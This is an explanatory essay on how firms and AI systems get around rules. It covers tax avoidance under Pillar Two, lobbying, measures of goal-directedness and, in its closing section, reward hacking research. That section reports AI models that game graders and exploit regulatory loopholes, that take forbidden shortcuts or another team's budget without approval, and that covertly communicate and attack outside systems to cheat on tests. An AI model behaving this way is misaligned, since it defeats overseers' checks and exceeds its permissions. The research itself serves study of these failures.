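The US Treasury's *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan* calls the deal a victory for American sovereignty and says it protects the research credit. Hoekstra (2026), in *Answer given by Mr Hoekstra on behalf of the European Commission*, says US companies in the EU remain subject to domestic top-up taxes and expects the deal to create a level playing field. A draft report by a European Parliament committee argues instead that the deal puts European groups at a disadvantage, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Minimum Tax Rules Hobble Europeans, EU Parliament Report Warns* (2026).

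Campaigners object mainly to the averaging. The FACT Coalition, a US corporate transparency group, argues that it leaves American companies more room to use havens. Its co-director, Zorka Milin, said in the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* that the deal "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the tax. Tax Justice Network's *EU losing 5 times Greenland's GDP to Trump's tax conquest* estimates that the EU loses €14 billion a year to tax avoidance by American companies, but that figure is for all their avoidance, not for the exemption. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *US Tax Carveout Is a Good Step Toward Needed Cross-Border Work* argues that there would have been little top-up tax to collect, because American companies usually pay more than the minimum already. If so, the exemption mostly saves them paperwork.

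The countries in the agreement will review its effects by 2029. According to RegFollower, the review will look for changes in corporate structures that shift profits. If American groups moved profit from havens that have a domestic top-up tax to havens that don't, that would be a clear sign of a tax goal. Groups might also move their parent companies to the United States. The tax lawyers Armitage and Perez (2026) write in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026* that the agreement "perhaps encourages" companies to locate there, which would reverse the inversions of the 2010s.

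### Lobbying and lawsuits

A firm that can't get around a rule can try to have it changed. The benefit usually goes to every firm the rule covers, including those that did nothing, so a firm that wants the change may still leave the lobbying to others. Paying for a lobbying campaign is therefore better evidence of a firm's goals than staying out of one.

The 2004 law that ended naked inversions also gave US companies a tax holiday. For one year they could bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, compared the tax savings of companies that had lobbied for the holiday with what those companies spent on lobbying, and found a return of more than $220 for each dollar.

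This is not the return that an extra dollar of lobbying would have earned:

- Companies that did not lobby got the same low rate. If Congress would have passed the holiday anyway, a single company's lobbying gained it nothing.
- Companies with large foreign profits had the most reason to lobby and also saved the most, whether or not their lobbying worked.
- The savings assume that companies would otherwise have brought the money home at 35 percent. Many would have left it abroad and paid nothing, so the holiday was worth less to them than the full 29.75 points.
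- The study covers a campaign that succeeded. Apple, Google and other companies campaigned for a second holiday in 2011 and did not get one. If only one campaign in ten succeeded, the average return would be about $22.

One error has the opposite effect. US disclosure rules do not require companies to split their lobbying costs by issue, so the total includes money they spent on other matters. These problems make it hard to know how well lobbying works, but they matter less for judging whether the companies had a tax goal, since the companies spent the money whether or not the lobbying worked.

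The US minimum tax on reported profit is a more recent example. The software company Strategy holds a large amount of bitcoin, and under accounting rules that took effect in 2025 it must report a rise in bitcoin's price as profit, even if it sells nothing. The tax on a $10 billion gain could have been $1.5 billion. Strategy and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase asked the Treasury to exclude such gains. The Treasury did so in September 2025, and Strategy said it no longer expected to owe the tax on them. The Treasury may have had its own reasons, as it was also loosening other parts of the tax.

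It is also unclear how much companies contributed to the American exemption from Pillar Two. McLeish (2026), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, praised the negotiators the day after the deal, but that does not show that lobbying produced it. A court challenge is better evidence of what some businesses wanted. In June 2024, before Trump's election, the American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce (AmFree) asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to strike down the backstop rule.

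AmFree has continued its case since the exemption. In September 2026 the Belgian court ruled that AmFree still had a sufficient interest in the case, according to Mondaq's *Belgian Constitutional Court Allows Landmark UTPR Case (Pillar Two) To Continue* (2026), which AmFree's lawyers wrote. Belgium had not yet put the exemption into its law, and the exemption would not benefit a Belgian subsidiary of an American group whose ultimate parent is outside the United States. The question now goes back to the EU's Court of Justice. If AmFree wins, the whole EU could lose the backstop, leaving only ten other jurisdictions enforcing it, according to Mondaq's *Pillar Two And The EU Law Challenges*.

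### The costs of broad rules

AmFree mainly objects that the backstop can tax a company on profits it never earned. A Belgian subsidiary that makes €2 million could owe €3 million because a sister company in a haven pays little tax. In a brief summarized by RegFollower (2025), a group of law professors replied that the rule is proportionate and that other long-accepted tax rules also reach across borders. A rule can be reasonable for the group as a whole and still be hard on one subsidiary, so both points can be true.

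A different problem with anti-avoidance rules is that a company may not know whether one applies until a court decides. In 2026 the EU's top court was considering the case of a Lithuanian company that paid dividends to its parent in Cyprus. Juliane Kokott, an adviser to the court, said in an opinion that passing such dividends on is not necessarily abuse, according to Deloitte's *CJEU Advocate General opines that pass-through dividends are not necessarily abuse* (2026). Until judges settle such questions, careful companies may give up legitimate arrangements while bolder ones risk using them.

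Koch, Rehrl and Spengel, in *More Is Not Always Better*, reviewed the anti-avoidance measures the EU has added since 2015 and concluded that they closed particular channels but raised little extra revenue compared with the complexity and compliance costs they created. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed narrowing some of them, partly because they overlap with the minimum tax, according to Loyens & Loeff's *EU Tax Simplification Series #1* (2026). Pinner (2026), in *EU Tax Reporting Break Would Send 'Worst Signal,' Panel Told*, reports that an EU lawmaker objected to a plan to exempt groups under the minimum tax from reporting potentially harmful arrangements.

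Precise rules, such as the IRS's formula for dividends paid before an inversion, are easier to obey because a company can work out its position in advance, but they leave gaps. Weisbach argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that they also become more complicated over time, as legislators add an exception for each new shelter, and that a broad anti-abuse rule lets the other rules stay simple. The minimum tax has not kept the rules simple so far. It began as a single number, and Bruegel calls the result unprecedentedly complex.

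| Question | Groups with parents outside the US | Groups with American parents |
|---|---|---|
| What did the rule block? | Paying less than 15% tax in any country | The same |
| What result was sought? | Low tax on profit booked in low-tax countries | The same, and less paperwork |
| What replaced the old route? | Refundable credits and other incentives, which governments supplied | An exemption from two of the three top-up taxes |
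| How fast? | Ireland raised its credit in the tax's first year | Political agreement after 18 months, relief from 2026 |
| How fully? | Unknown; effective tax rates rose in 2024 | Unknown; it depends on profit in places without a domestic top-up tax |
| At what cost? | To firms, compliance work; to governments, the credits | To firms, lobbying and legal fees; to other governments, lost top-up tax |

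## Whether the goal belongs to the firm

There is little doubt that the software company Strategy wanted bitcoin gains left out of the minimum tax, since it asked the Treasury to exclude them. It is harder to say whose goal is involved when a whole industry offsets a tax increase. The US market for loose tobacco escaped 86 percent of one, but much of that could have come from smokers switching products. Even when a single company finds another way to avoid a tax, the goal may have been that of its advisers, managers or shareholders.

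### Survival without adaptation

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists can predict how an industry will respond to a change without assuming that any firm in it responds. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gasoline stations. Soon everyone still moving is on that road. If the gasoline is moved to another road, the travelers stranded there set off again, so the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed route.

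He applied the idea to a rise in wages. Suppose every businessman tells a survey that he has not adjusted his workforce. The rise still gives firms that use less labor for each dollar of equipment lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive. The industry's average ratio of labor to capital falls, just as it would if firms had replaced workers with machines.

Alchian did not deny that firms have purposes. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists praise his paper as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defense of the assumption that firms maximize profit. On the mainstream reading, competition leaves only firms that behave as if they were seeking profit, whatever their actual goals.

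### Splitting a recovery into its parts

Economists who study productivity have a way to separate the two processes. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, describe an industry's productivity as the average over its plants, weighted by each plant's share of, for example, output. The average can change because plants change, because sales move between them, or because plants open and close. The same arithmetic works for the cost of a rule. In this invented industry, the costs are what the rule adds per $100 of sales:

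| Firm | Share of sales, year 1 | Cost, year 1 | Share of sales, year 5 | Cost, year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $10 | 40% | $6 |
| B | 30% | $2 | 45% | $2 |
| C | 20% | $10 | Closed | n/a |
| D | Not yet open | n/a | 15% | $2 |
| Industry average | | $7.60 | | $3.60 |

Firm A finds a partial way around the rule. Firm B happens to fit the rule from the start and never changes. The Griliches and Regev formula, given in *Frontier Firms, Inefficiency and Productivity Dynamics*, splits the $4.00 fall into four parts. The benchmark is $5.60, the midpoint of the two industry averages.

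| Part | Calculation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Within firms | A's average share × its change in cost: 0.45 × (6 − 10) | −$1.80 |
| Between firms | Change in share × distance from the benchmark: −0.10 × (8 − 5.60) for A, 0.15 × (2 − 5.60) for B | −$0.78 |
| Entry | D's share × its distance from the benchmark: 0.15 × (2 − 5.60) | −$0.54 |
| Exit | C's share × its distance from the benchmark, subtracted: −0.20 × (10 − 5.60) | −$0.88 |

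The industry's recovery share is 4.00/7.60, or 53 percent. Firm A's own adjustment accounts for 24 percentage points of that, and the other 29 come from changes in which firms make the sales. Some of those 29 points may be the result of deliberate action, since someone may have founded firm D to exploit the gap in the rule, but they are not evidence that any existing firm changed its means.

The split depends on the method, since holding A's share at its starting 50 percent would raise the within-firm part to $2.00, while holding it at its final 40 percent would lower it to $1.60. It also depends on the period. Foster and colleagues report that in US manufacturing, plants opening and closing account for 15 to 20 percent of job creation and destruction over one year but about 40 percent over five years. Entry and exit therefore probably explain little of a recovery within a few months, although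 customers can still switch suppliers quickly. An analyst studying firms should also use firm data, because plant data would count a company that closes one plant and expands another as a shift between producers, even though the company has adapted.

Mortgage lending shows both processes. In *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) report that the share of US home loans made by shadow banks, which lend without taking deposits, nearly doubled from 2007 to 2015. Traditional banks shrank in the markets where regulation had tightened most, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. In an earlier draft, Buchak and colleagues (2017) used a model to attribute about 60 percent of shadow banks' growth to regulation and about 30 percent to technology. This is mostly a recovery by the market, since the regulated banks lost the business.

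Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking*, found that shadow banks replace traditional banks mainly in loans that are easy to sell, and that traditional banks also adapt by switching between keeping loans and selling them. Only this switching is evidence about the goals of the banks that the rules constrained.

A change within one firm can still be due to luck. Alchian used an example from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company that has kept its taxes low for decades may likewise be one of a few lucky survivors from a large starting group.

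Repeated rule changes help to exclude luck. If one firm in 20 happens, for unrelated reasons, to make a change that gets around a new rule, about 50 of every 1,000 firms will seem to have avoided it deliberately. The chance that a particular firm will get around three separate rules this way is only 1 in 8,000, assuming that success under one rule has no bearing on success under the next. That assumption would be wrong if the same adviser found the gap each time.

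### Advisers

Alchian pointed out that when nobody can tell in advance which action is best, managers imitate what successful firms have in common. Copying others also lets managers avoid decisions that would look inexcusable if they went wrong. A tax structure can therefore spread among companies whose managers barely understand it.

In several cases, one designer found a scheme for many firms. Advisers were discussing the Maltese version of the Double Irish within weeks of Ireland's announcement, and more than 3,000 institutions joined Promontory's network for splitting large deposits. Shared auditors, lenders and directors could also spread a scheme between companies.

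A company can buy a workaround from an adviser and still have a goal of its own. Romeo would have wanted to reach Juliet even if someone else had shown him the way around the wall. Companies also turn advisers away, as most of those in Graham and colleagues' survey had done, so an adviser's enthusiasm alone is not enough to determine what a company does.

If a scheme spreads through an adviser, that adviser's clients should adopt it at about the same time, while similar companies with other advisers do not. But companies that want low taxes may choose advisers known for providing them, so this pattern cannot show whether the goal is the company's or the adviser's. Companies that lose an adviser for unrelated reasons, such as a merger between accounting firms, would be more informative. If a company's tax bill then rises and it hires another adviser to lower it, the goal was the company's.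 If the bill stays high although other advisers offer similar schemes, the goal was probably the old adviser's.

### Managers' pay and owners' demands

Managers and shareholders often want the same thing, so the useful cases are those where their interests differ. Suppose a scheme saves a company $10 million in tax but costs $12 million in fees and extra staff, and the tax team's bonus is 5 percent of any tax saved. The team gains $500,000 and the shareholders lose $2.5 million, including the bonus. If the scheme goes ahead, the company as a whole is not pursuing profit. It might be pursuing low tax for its own sake, or the team might be pursuing its bonus. Ending the bonus would distinguish these explanations, because a company that wanted low tax for its own sake would keep buying such schemes.

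The board wrote the bonus formula, however, so an analyst could count the tax team and the board as one system, just as Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat together with its designers. If the board notices the loss and rewrites the formula, that larger system has adapted in pursuit of profit, even though the team itself had a different goal.

There is some evidence that owners affect which result a company seeks, since private companies in the same survey put cash tax ahead of the reported tax rate more often than listed companies did. Bilicka and Traini's work on leaks suggests that some tax haven subsidiaries may have served managers instead of owners. Dyreng and colleagues followed executives between companies and found that part of the goal moved with them.

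One practical test is whose incentives must change before the tax avoidance stops. If a company keeps finding ways to hold its taxes down after replacing its executives and advisers, the goal belongs to the company for a regulator's purposes. But if the avoidance stops when one bonus ends, it would be more useful for the regulator to focus on bonuses.

### How well a goal predicts behavior

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which scores how strongly a system's behavior points to a given goal. A system scores highly if assuming that it pursues the goal makes its behavior much easier to predict.

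1. The analyst chooses the decision to study and a utility function, which scores the possible outcomes. For a company, the score could be the tax it saves.
2. For each level of success, the analyst works out the most random behavior that would achieve it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does.
3. From these patterns, the analyst picks the one that best predicts what the system actually did.
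4. The result is the average logarithm of the probability that this pattern gave to the system's choices, minus the same figure for a guess that treats every option as equally likely.

Their example is a mouse that can see whether the cheese is on its left or right and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. Its score is

(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

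Now suppose a company books its profit each year in either country X or country Y. With invented behavior, its scores for the goal of low tax would be:

| Which country is cheaper | What the company does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Changes unpredictably, X half the time | Picks the cheaper one in 8 years out of 10 | 0.19 |
| Changes unpredictably, X half the time | Always picks the cheaper one | 0.69 |
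| Changes unpredictably, X half the time | Always picks X | 0 |
| Always X | Always picks X | 0.69 |

The company in the last row gets the maximum score even if it stays in X out of habit. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the conditions a system actually meets. They suggest that interventions might separate true goals from ones that happen to fit, but leave this to future work. A company that always picked the more expensive country would also score 0.69, because consistent failure is no more likely to happen by accident than consistent success.

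The analyst has to know what the company chose and also what its other options would have led to. Tax is a good subject for this because tax law determines how much the company would have owed under many of the options it did not take.

The choice of goal can inflate the score. Any company that behaves predictably scores the maximum for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so "books its profit in Ireland" is a poor choice of goal. Easy goals are also uninformative. In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area from one square to four, and the score of the best strategy fell from 37.8 to 18.9 because many more strategies would have reached the target. Paying less than 25 percent tax is weak evidence of a goal if nearly every company does it.

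The measure alone also cannot settle whose goal a company serves. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's decisions affect a final result only through an intermediate one, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate result as for the final one. If a company's tax decisions affect its managers' bonuses only through reported profit, the company will score at least as high for reported profit as for the bonuses, even if the managers care only about the bonuses. Changing the bonus formula would make it possible to tell the two goals apart.

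### How much of its ability a firm uses

A company that cannot avoid more tax can look just like one that does not try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, dealt with this problem in AI systems by comparing a model's results with what its abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

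In one experiment, researchers asked language models to build towers from blocks whose heights the models could measure only roughly. They also tested each model on measuring alone, then simulated the towers it would build if it measured equally well during the larger task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step of the larger task than when it was the whole task. Most of the models, which dated from spring 2025 or earlier, did not fully use their abilities on at least some tasks, and telling one of them to "really go for it" helped only a little.

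The recovery share, (C1 − C2) / (C1 − C0), has the same form. It becomes a measure like Everitt and colleagues' when Cmin, the lowest cost the firm could reach with its existing money, staff and subsidiaries, replaces C0, the cost before the rule. C1, the cost of carrying on unchanged, stands in for the random result, because nobody knows what a random tax structure would look like.

For the hypothetical company whose tax bill rises from $17 million to $27 million if it does nothing, invented values of C2 and Cmin give:

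| Situation | Pays (C2) | Could pay (Cmin) | Recovery share | Share of ability used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has few options | $22 million | $21 million | 50% | 83% |
| It turned down a cheaper scheme | $22 million | $17 million | 50% | 50% |
| It regained its old bill but could go lower | $17 million | $12 million | 100% | 67% |
| It has no route left | $27 million | $27 million | 0% | Undefined (0/0) |

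The last row is like the case of Oregon's payday lenders, if they really had no profitable way to stay. Their recovery share of zero looks like a failed test, but the undefined ratio correctly shows that their case didn't test whether they pursue a goal.

Cmin is hard to estimate. An analyst could estimate it from schemes the company is known to have rejected, or from the methods it uses in another country. If the company was not trying hard in that country either, the estimate of Cmin will be too high and the company will seem to use more of its ability than it does. Everitt and colleagues face the same difficulty, because they must assume that models use more of their ability on small tasks than on large ones.

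Their ratio also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions. A model trained to finish quickly may take few measurements because it is pursuing that other goal. Companies have no such instructions, so the analyst has to choose the goal. A retailer that pays more tax to protect its brand would score low for tax avoidance but might score high for long-run profit.

### Whether the answer depends on the observer

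Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can say whether a system has agency, the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, without first making four choices. For a company, they would be:

- **Where the system ends.** The company may or may not include its advisers, and a subsidiary may count as a system of its own.
- **What counts as the source of an action.** The directors of an Irish subsidiary may make a decision or merely sign what the parent company sends them.
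- **What counts as really pursuing a goal.** Any system can be described as pursuing something. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.
- **What counts as adapting.** A company that always books profit wherever tax is lowest moves its profit when rates change, but it never changes its rule.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similar conclusion by asking how precisely an observer should describe a goal. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A company may want low tax, low tax this year, or lower tax than its rivals. They also point out that the standard models treat everything around the agent as a passive environment. If a second mouse competes for the cheese, each has to guess what the other will do, and the calculations soon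 become unmanageable. Regulators and tax departments are in much the same position. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness describe how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system, but accept that they can be useful.

Much of this is right, and Kenton and colleagues say themselves that their method depends on which variables the analyst includes. But once an observer has fixed the boundary and the candidate goals, the observer has no say in how the company responds to a new rule. Abel and colleagues note that behavior leaves a system's goal undetermined "without intervention", and intervening is what a rule change does. Suppose a company has booked its profit in Ireland for ten years. Three descriptions of its goal fit that record equally well, but they predict different responses:

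| Rule change | If it wants to be in Ireland | If it wants low foreign tax | If it wants low total tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland raises its tax rate far above other countries' | Stays | Moves its profit | Moves its profit |
| The home government collects whatever tax the company saves abroad | Stays | Keeps its foreign tax low | Has no reason left to keep profit abroad |

The same approach works for the firm's boundary. Observers who disagree about whether a company and its adviser are one system or two can still check whether the tax bill changes when the adviser leaves.

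A series of rule changes can only separate goals that would lead to different responses to the changes actually made. It cannot exclude every possible description of a firm's goal, such as a desire for low tax until 2040. The observer also has to choose the frame before seeing the results. For the 2009 tobacco tax, an analyst who chose afterward could report a recovery of 93 percent for a relabeled pound, 86 percent for the market, or zero for a maker that kept selling roll-your-own tobacco.

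## Nearest unblocked strategies in AI systems

From 2004 to 2016 the US government kept tightening its rules on inversions, and companies kept finding the closest kind of merger that the new rules allowed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, expects AI systems to behave in much the same way if their developers correct them one bad behavior at a time. He uses the term "nearest unblocked strategy" for the option a system turns to after a correction.

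### An optimum just outside the ban

Suppose a developer builds a system that picks whichever action scores highest on some objective, and it picks a harmful one. If the developer adds a penalty that covers that action, the system will pick the best action that the penalty does not cover. The new action will probably resemble the old one, because similar actions tend to score well for the same reasons.

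In a simple version, the options are points on a line, and option x scores 100 − (x − 10)². The best option, 10, scores 100. If the developer penalizes everything from 9 to 11, the system moves just past the edge of the range and scores almost 99. If the penalty covers everything from 5 to 15, the system still scores almost 75. Making the penalty larger hardly matters. For the range from 9 to 11, penalties of 2 points and 1,000 points have the same effect, because the system avoids both.

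Yudkowsky's own example is an AI system built to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with chores. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the developers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, then to a new drug that is not on the developers' list, then to paying people to administer heroin, then to advertising heroin. The developers widen the penalty each time. Eventually the system goes back to doing chores and the problem seems solved. But it keeps getting more capable until nobody can edit it against its will, and then it finds that it can alter people's brains to keep them permanently flooded with natural opiates.

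Yudkowsky expects the problem under three conditions:

- The system chooses actions by their results, or runs some other search in which a replacement can meet the same criterion as the blocked option.
- The range of options is too rich for anyone to list all the close substitutes. In tic-tac-toe, a programmer can forbid the center square and check that no other square does the same job. Nobody can do that for drugs or tax structures.
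- The developers cannot state exactly what they value. Chess programmers don't have to keep adding patches because the rules of chess define a win.

Yudkowsky thinks a single general ban on harmful options, which would avoid the problem, is much harder to write than it sounds. Even a simple word like "poisonous" covers an extremely complicated set of molecules. Governments have the same difficulty with phrases like "economic substance".

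Yudkowsky himself draws the comparison with business, though he thinks people obeying the law are a poor analogy for a mathematical algorithm. He says that when businesses expect no punishment for following the letter of a law and ignoring its spirit, outlawing a profitable practice very often leads to a similar one that barely complies. The tobacco makers who relabeled their product fit this description well, but Oregon's payday lenders do not, since most of them closed.

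### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the argument was basically sensible but drew a different conclusion from it. He thought it was hopeless to design a system that maximizes an explicit objective minus penalties for known bad solutions. He expected such a system to fail for many other reasons too, so he did not think reasonable developers would build one. Yudkowsky suspected that their real disagreement was about whether advanced systems would end up picking the best option from a rich set whatever their design. He was willing to bet that even systems built to do what people approve of would turn out this way once someone worked out the details.

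A commenter on *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a LessWrong post that restates the problem, made the more practical objection that the people who patch today's chatbots know them well enough to tell when the model itself needs fixing and how to write a fairly general patch.

At least one early program behaved as Yudkowsky describes. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to keep part of its tonnage out of the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko's method led to a fleet that used warships as the tenders, which prompted a change in the rules.

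### A simulation built from real regulations

Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which they score a model's outputs and adjust the model to produce more of the kinds that score well. This often leads to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked whether such training would also lead a model to exploit loopholes in laws and regulations.

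They built 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 come from real rules, covering subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy, airline tickets and international profit shifting. The researchers removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 are invented institutions with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those institutions into fictional worlds. Training went in rounds:

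1. The model reads the rules, its role, the points for each outcome and the fixes so far. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes.
2. It writes a group of plans in ordinary language.
3. A second AI model translates each plan into actions, works out their consequences and scores them. The first model never sees the list of possible actions.
4. A plan that breaks an existing fix earns nothing. Any other valid plan earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank in the group.
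5. The system writes a new fix for each loophole that worked and adds it to the list.

A plan that sets a new record can therefore earn up to 2 points. Repeating the plan after the fix earns zero, however well it would have done. Each round is a small perturbation test, and the model doesn't control when the rules change.

Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three search methods that leave the model unchanged. Recall is the share of real amendments that the plans would have made necessary, and precision is the share of plans that match a real amendment.

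| Method, on the 32 real rule systems | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Writing many plans in one pass | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Asking again each round with the growing list of fixes | 42.81% | 79.32% |
| Combining and mutating earlier plans | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% |

As the top row shows, the model could already come up with more than half of the loopholes before any training, so training added only 7.5 percentage points. These regulations and their amendments are public, and the model may have read about them. On the invented institutions, reinforcement learning had a recall of about 52 percent, no better than the best of the other methods, and on the fictional ones it did worse than writing many plans in one pass. Liu and colleagues attribute this to there being little left to find once the model has found the planted loopholes.

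There is better evidence that training taught the model something general. A model trained only on the real rules had recall more than 15 points higher on the invented and fictional systems than a model trained directly on those systems. Knowledge of old amendments would not explain that. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Kunvar Thaman cites other research suggesting that models that learn to exploit loopholes in one setting may do so elsewhere, and may also become more deceptive.

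### Heavier penalties and a hundred rounds

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of points the simulator deducted for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, from zero to 20 times the normal number. With heavier penalties the model took longer to find its first loophole, but recall stayed roughly the same. This fits the example of points on a line, since a plan that avoids the penalized outcome loses no points when the penalty goes up. When they tried several changes to the training process on three of the rule systems, the most effective reduced average recall from 70 to 57 percent by making the plans less varied.

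Most runs lasted ten rounds. For five of the real rule systems, the researchers continued to 100:

| Simulated rules | Different loopholes found | Round with the best score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 70% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 70% |
| Government procurement | 46 | 50 | 80% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 80% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 | 30% |

The model kept finding loopholes throughout, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that patching does not solve the problem. Many of the fixes addressed a plan's wording or visible result, so later plans could keep the same mechanism while sounding more compliant. But the best scores came well before the last round, and in that round no plans passed in four of the five systems. These results suggest that the fixes made the search for loopholes much less rewarding but did not stop it. The inversion rules had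 a similar effect on companies.

The drug patent simulation is the most striking case. Under US law, a brand-name drug company can delay approval of a generic copy for 30 months by suing its maker. Companies used to obtain several delays in a row, until Congress limited them in 2003 to one per generic application. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law can apply when a brand-name company pays a generic maker to settle and stay out of the market. Bills against other tactics, such as moving patients to a slightly changed version of the drug, had still not passed in 2026.

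The loopholes the model found required fixes in the same order as they did historically. The first fix limited the repeated delays, the next ones dealt with settlement payments, and later ones covered tactics that Congress has discussed but not banned. Liu and colleagues describe this as a tendency that may not hold elsewhere. The order may match because the model already knew the history, or because both the companies and the model started with the most profitable loophole.

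The recall figures also need caution. One plan for airline tickets matched nine of the ten real amendments, so a broad plan can produce high recall without much exploration. An AI model decided what counted as a match, though it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 cases. Liu and colleagues say their results are evidence of a mechanism and do not measure economic damage. They tested five open models without tools and no closed frontier models. They tried only defenses that changed the model or its training, so the results don't rule out that human review or formal checks of a rule would work better.

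### When the permitted route stops working

A model that changes over many rounds of training is a little like an industry that changes over the years. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) instead tested whether a finished model would reroute mid-task. It gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules forbade in most versions.

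Models took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official procedure worked, and in 37 of 210 when the researchers made it impossible to finish the task that way. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference.

The recovery share can be calculated here if failing the task counts as the loss. Models finished 98.9 percent of tasks in versions where the official procedure worked and 12 percent when it was blocked. A model that never took the shortcut would have finished none of the blocked tasks, so the recovery share is 12/98.9, or about 12 percent. This is far below the tobacco market's 86 percent, but the tobacco makers' new route was legal, while the rules here forbade the shortcut. Taking it is therefore closer to tax evasion than to avoidance, and the recovery share is low partly because most models obeyed the rules.

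The models that took shortcuts behaved much like Romeo, who climbs a wall to reach Juliet. A review of the 86 shortcuts taken across all versions of the tasks found that 83 served the task. In 74 of those 83, the model had tried the official procedure first. Models also used a permitted shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it did nothing for the task, which is hard to explain if they were taking shortcuts out of habit.

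Like firms, the models differed widely. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. In one budget task, GPT-5.5 reported that it was still short of money and left the task unfinished, while another model took money from another team's budget without approval. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against the users. They warn that the effect of blocking the official procedure may be specific to these tasks.

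### Patches that failed and one that held

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a similar pattern in training a model to fix bugs in real software projects. The correct fix was sometimes in the project's later history, and agents could look it up. Later in training, agents found new ways of getting the same information from the internet. They needed internet access for documentation and software packages, so instead of disconnecting them, the developers added a broader block that also told the agent what it had done wrong. After checking the agents' work by hand, the developers reported that the cheating was "effectively eliminated". This is one kind of cheating in one training setup, but it is evidence against the idea that every patch leads to another workaround.

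*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a more systematic approach. An AI adversary looks for answers that score well under a grading rubric without deserving to, the system repairs the rubric, and the adversary attacks again. In 247 of 293 first-round cases (84 percent), the adversary found a new exploit in the repaired rubric, which a second round of repairs then closed. The repairs raised the share of tasks on which an honest answer outscored the exploit from 0.1 percent to 33 percent.

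*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by MIRI, finds that agents often escalate when developers close one way of cheating. Its most serious example is from OpenAI, where models in training exploited an internal software system for over two months, at first to pass messages to one another and later to control the system. OpenAI discovered this in early July 2026, took away the models' access and patched the weaknesses. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterward they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking.

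Rogero's review for MIRI reports mixed evidence. Some researchers found that more capable models cheat more, while others found that they cheat less. MIRI has long warned about this kind of behavior, so one would expect its review to choose alarming examples.

### Which loophole a model finds

For one kind of training, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found that a measure they called exposure predicts where a blocked system moves better than the resemblance to the old option that the word "nearest" suggests. They trained a small model to solve math problems, with an AI judge deciding which answers to reward. The judges sometimes accepted worthless answers, such as a bare claim to be correct. The exposure of each kind of worthless answer is how often the model produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it.

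Each training step had 256 answers. If the model uses a trick 4 percent of the time and the judge accepts it 60 percent of the time, the model earns

256 × 0.04 × 0.60 = 6.1

undeserved rewards per step. A trick that the judge accepts 90 percent of the time, but that the model uses only 0.3 percent of the time, earns 0.7. The model is likely to take up the more common trick first, even though the judge catches it more often. In all 12 of the main runs in which the model learned to exploit the judge, it started with the trick that had the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

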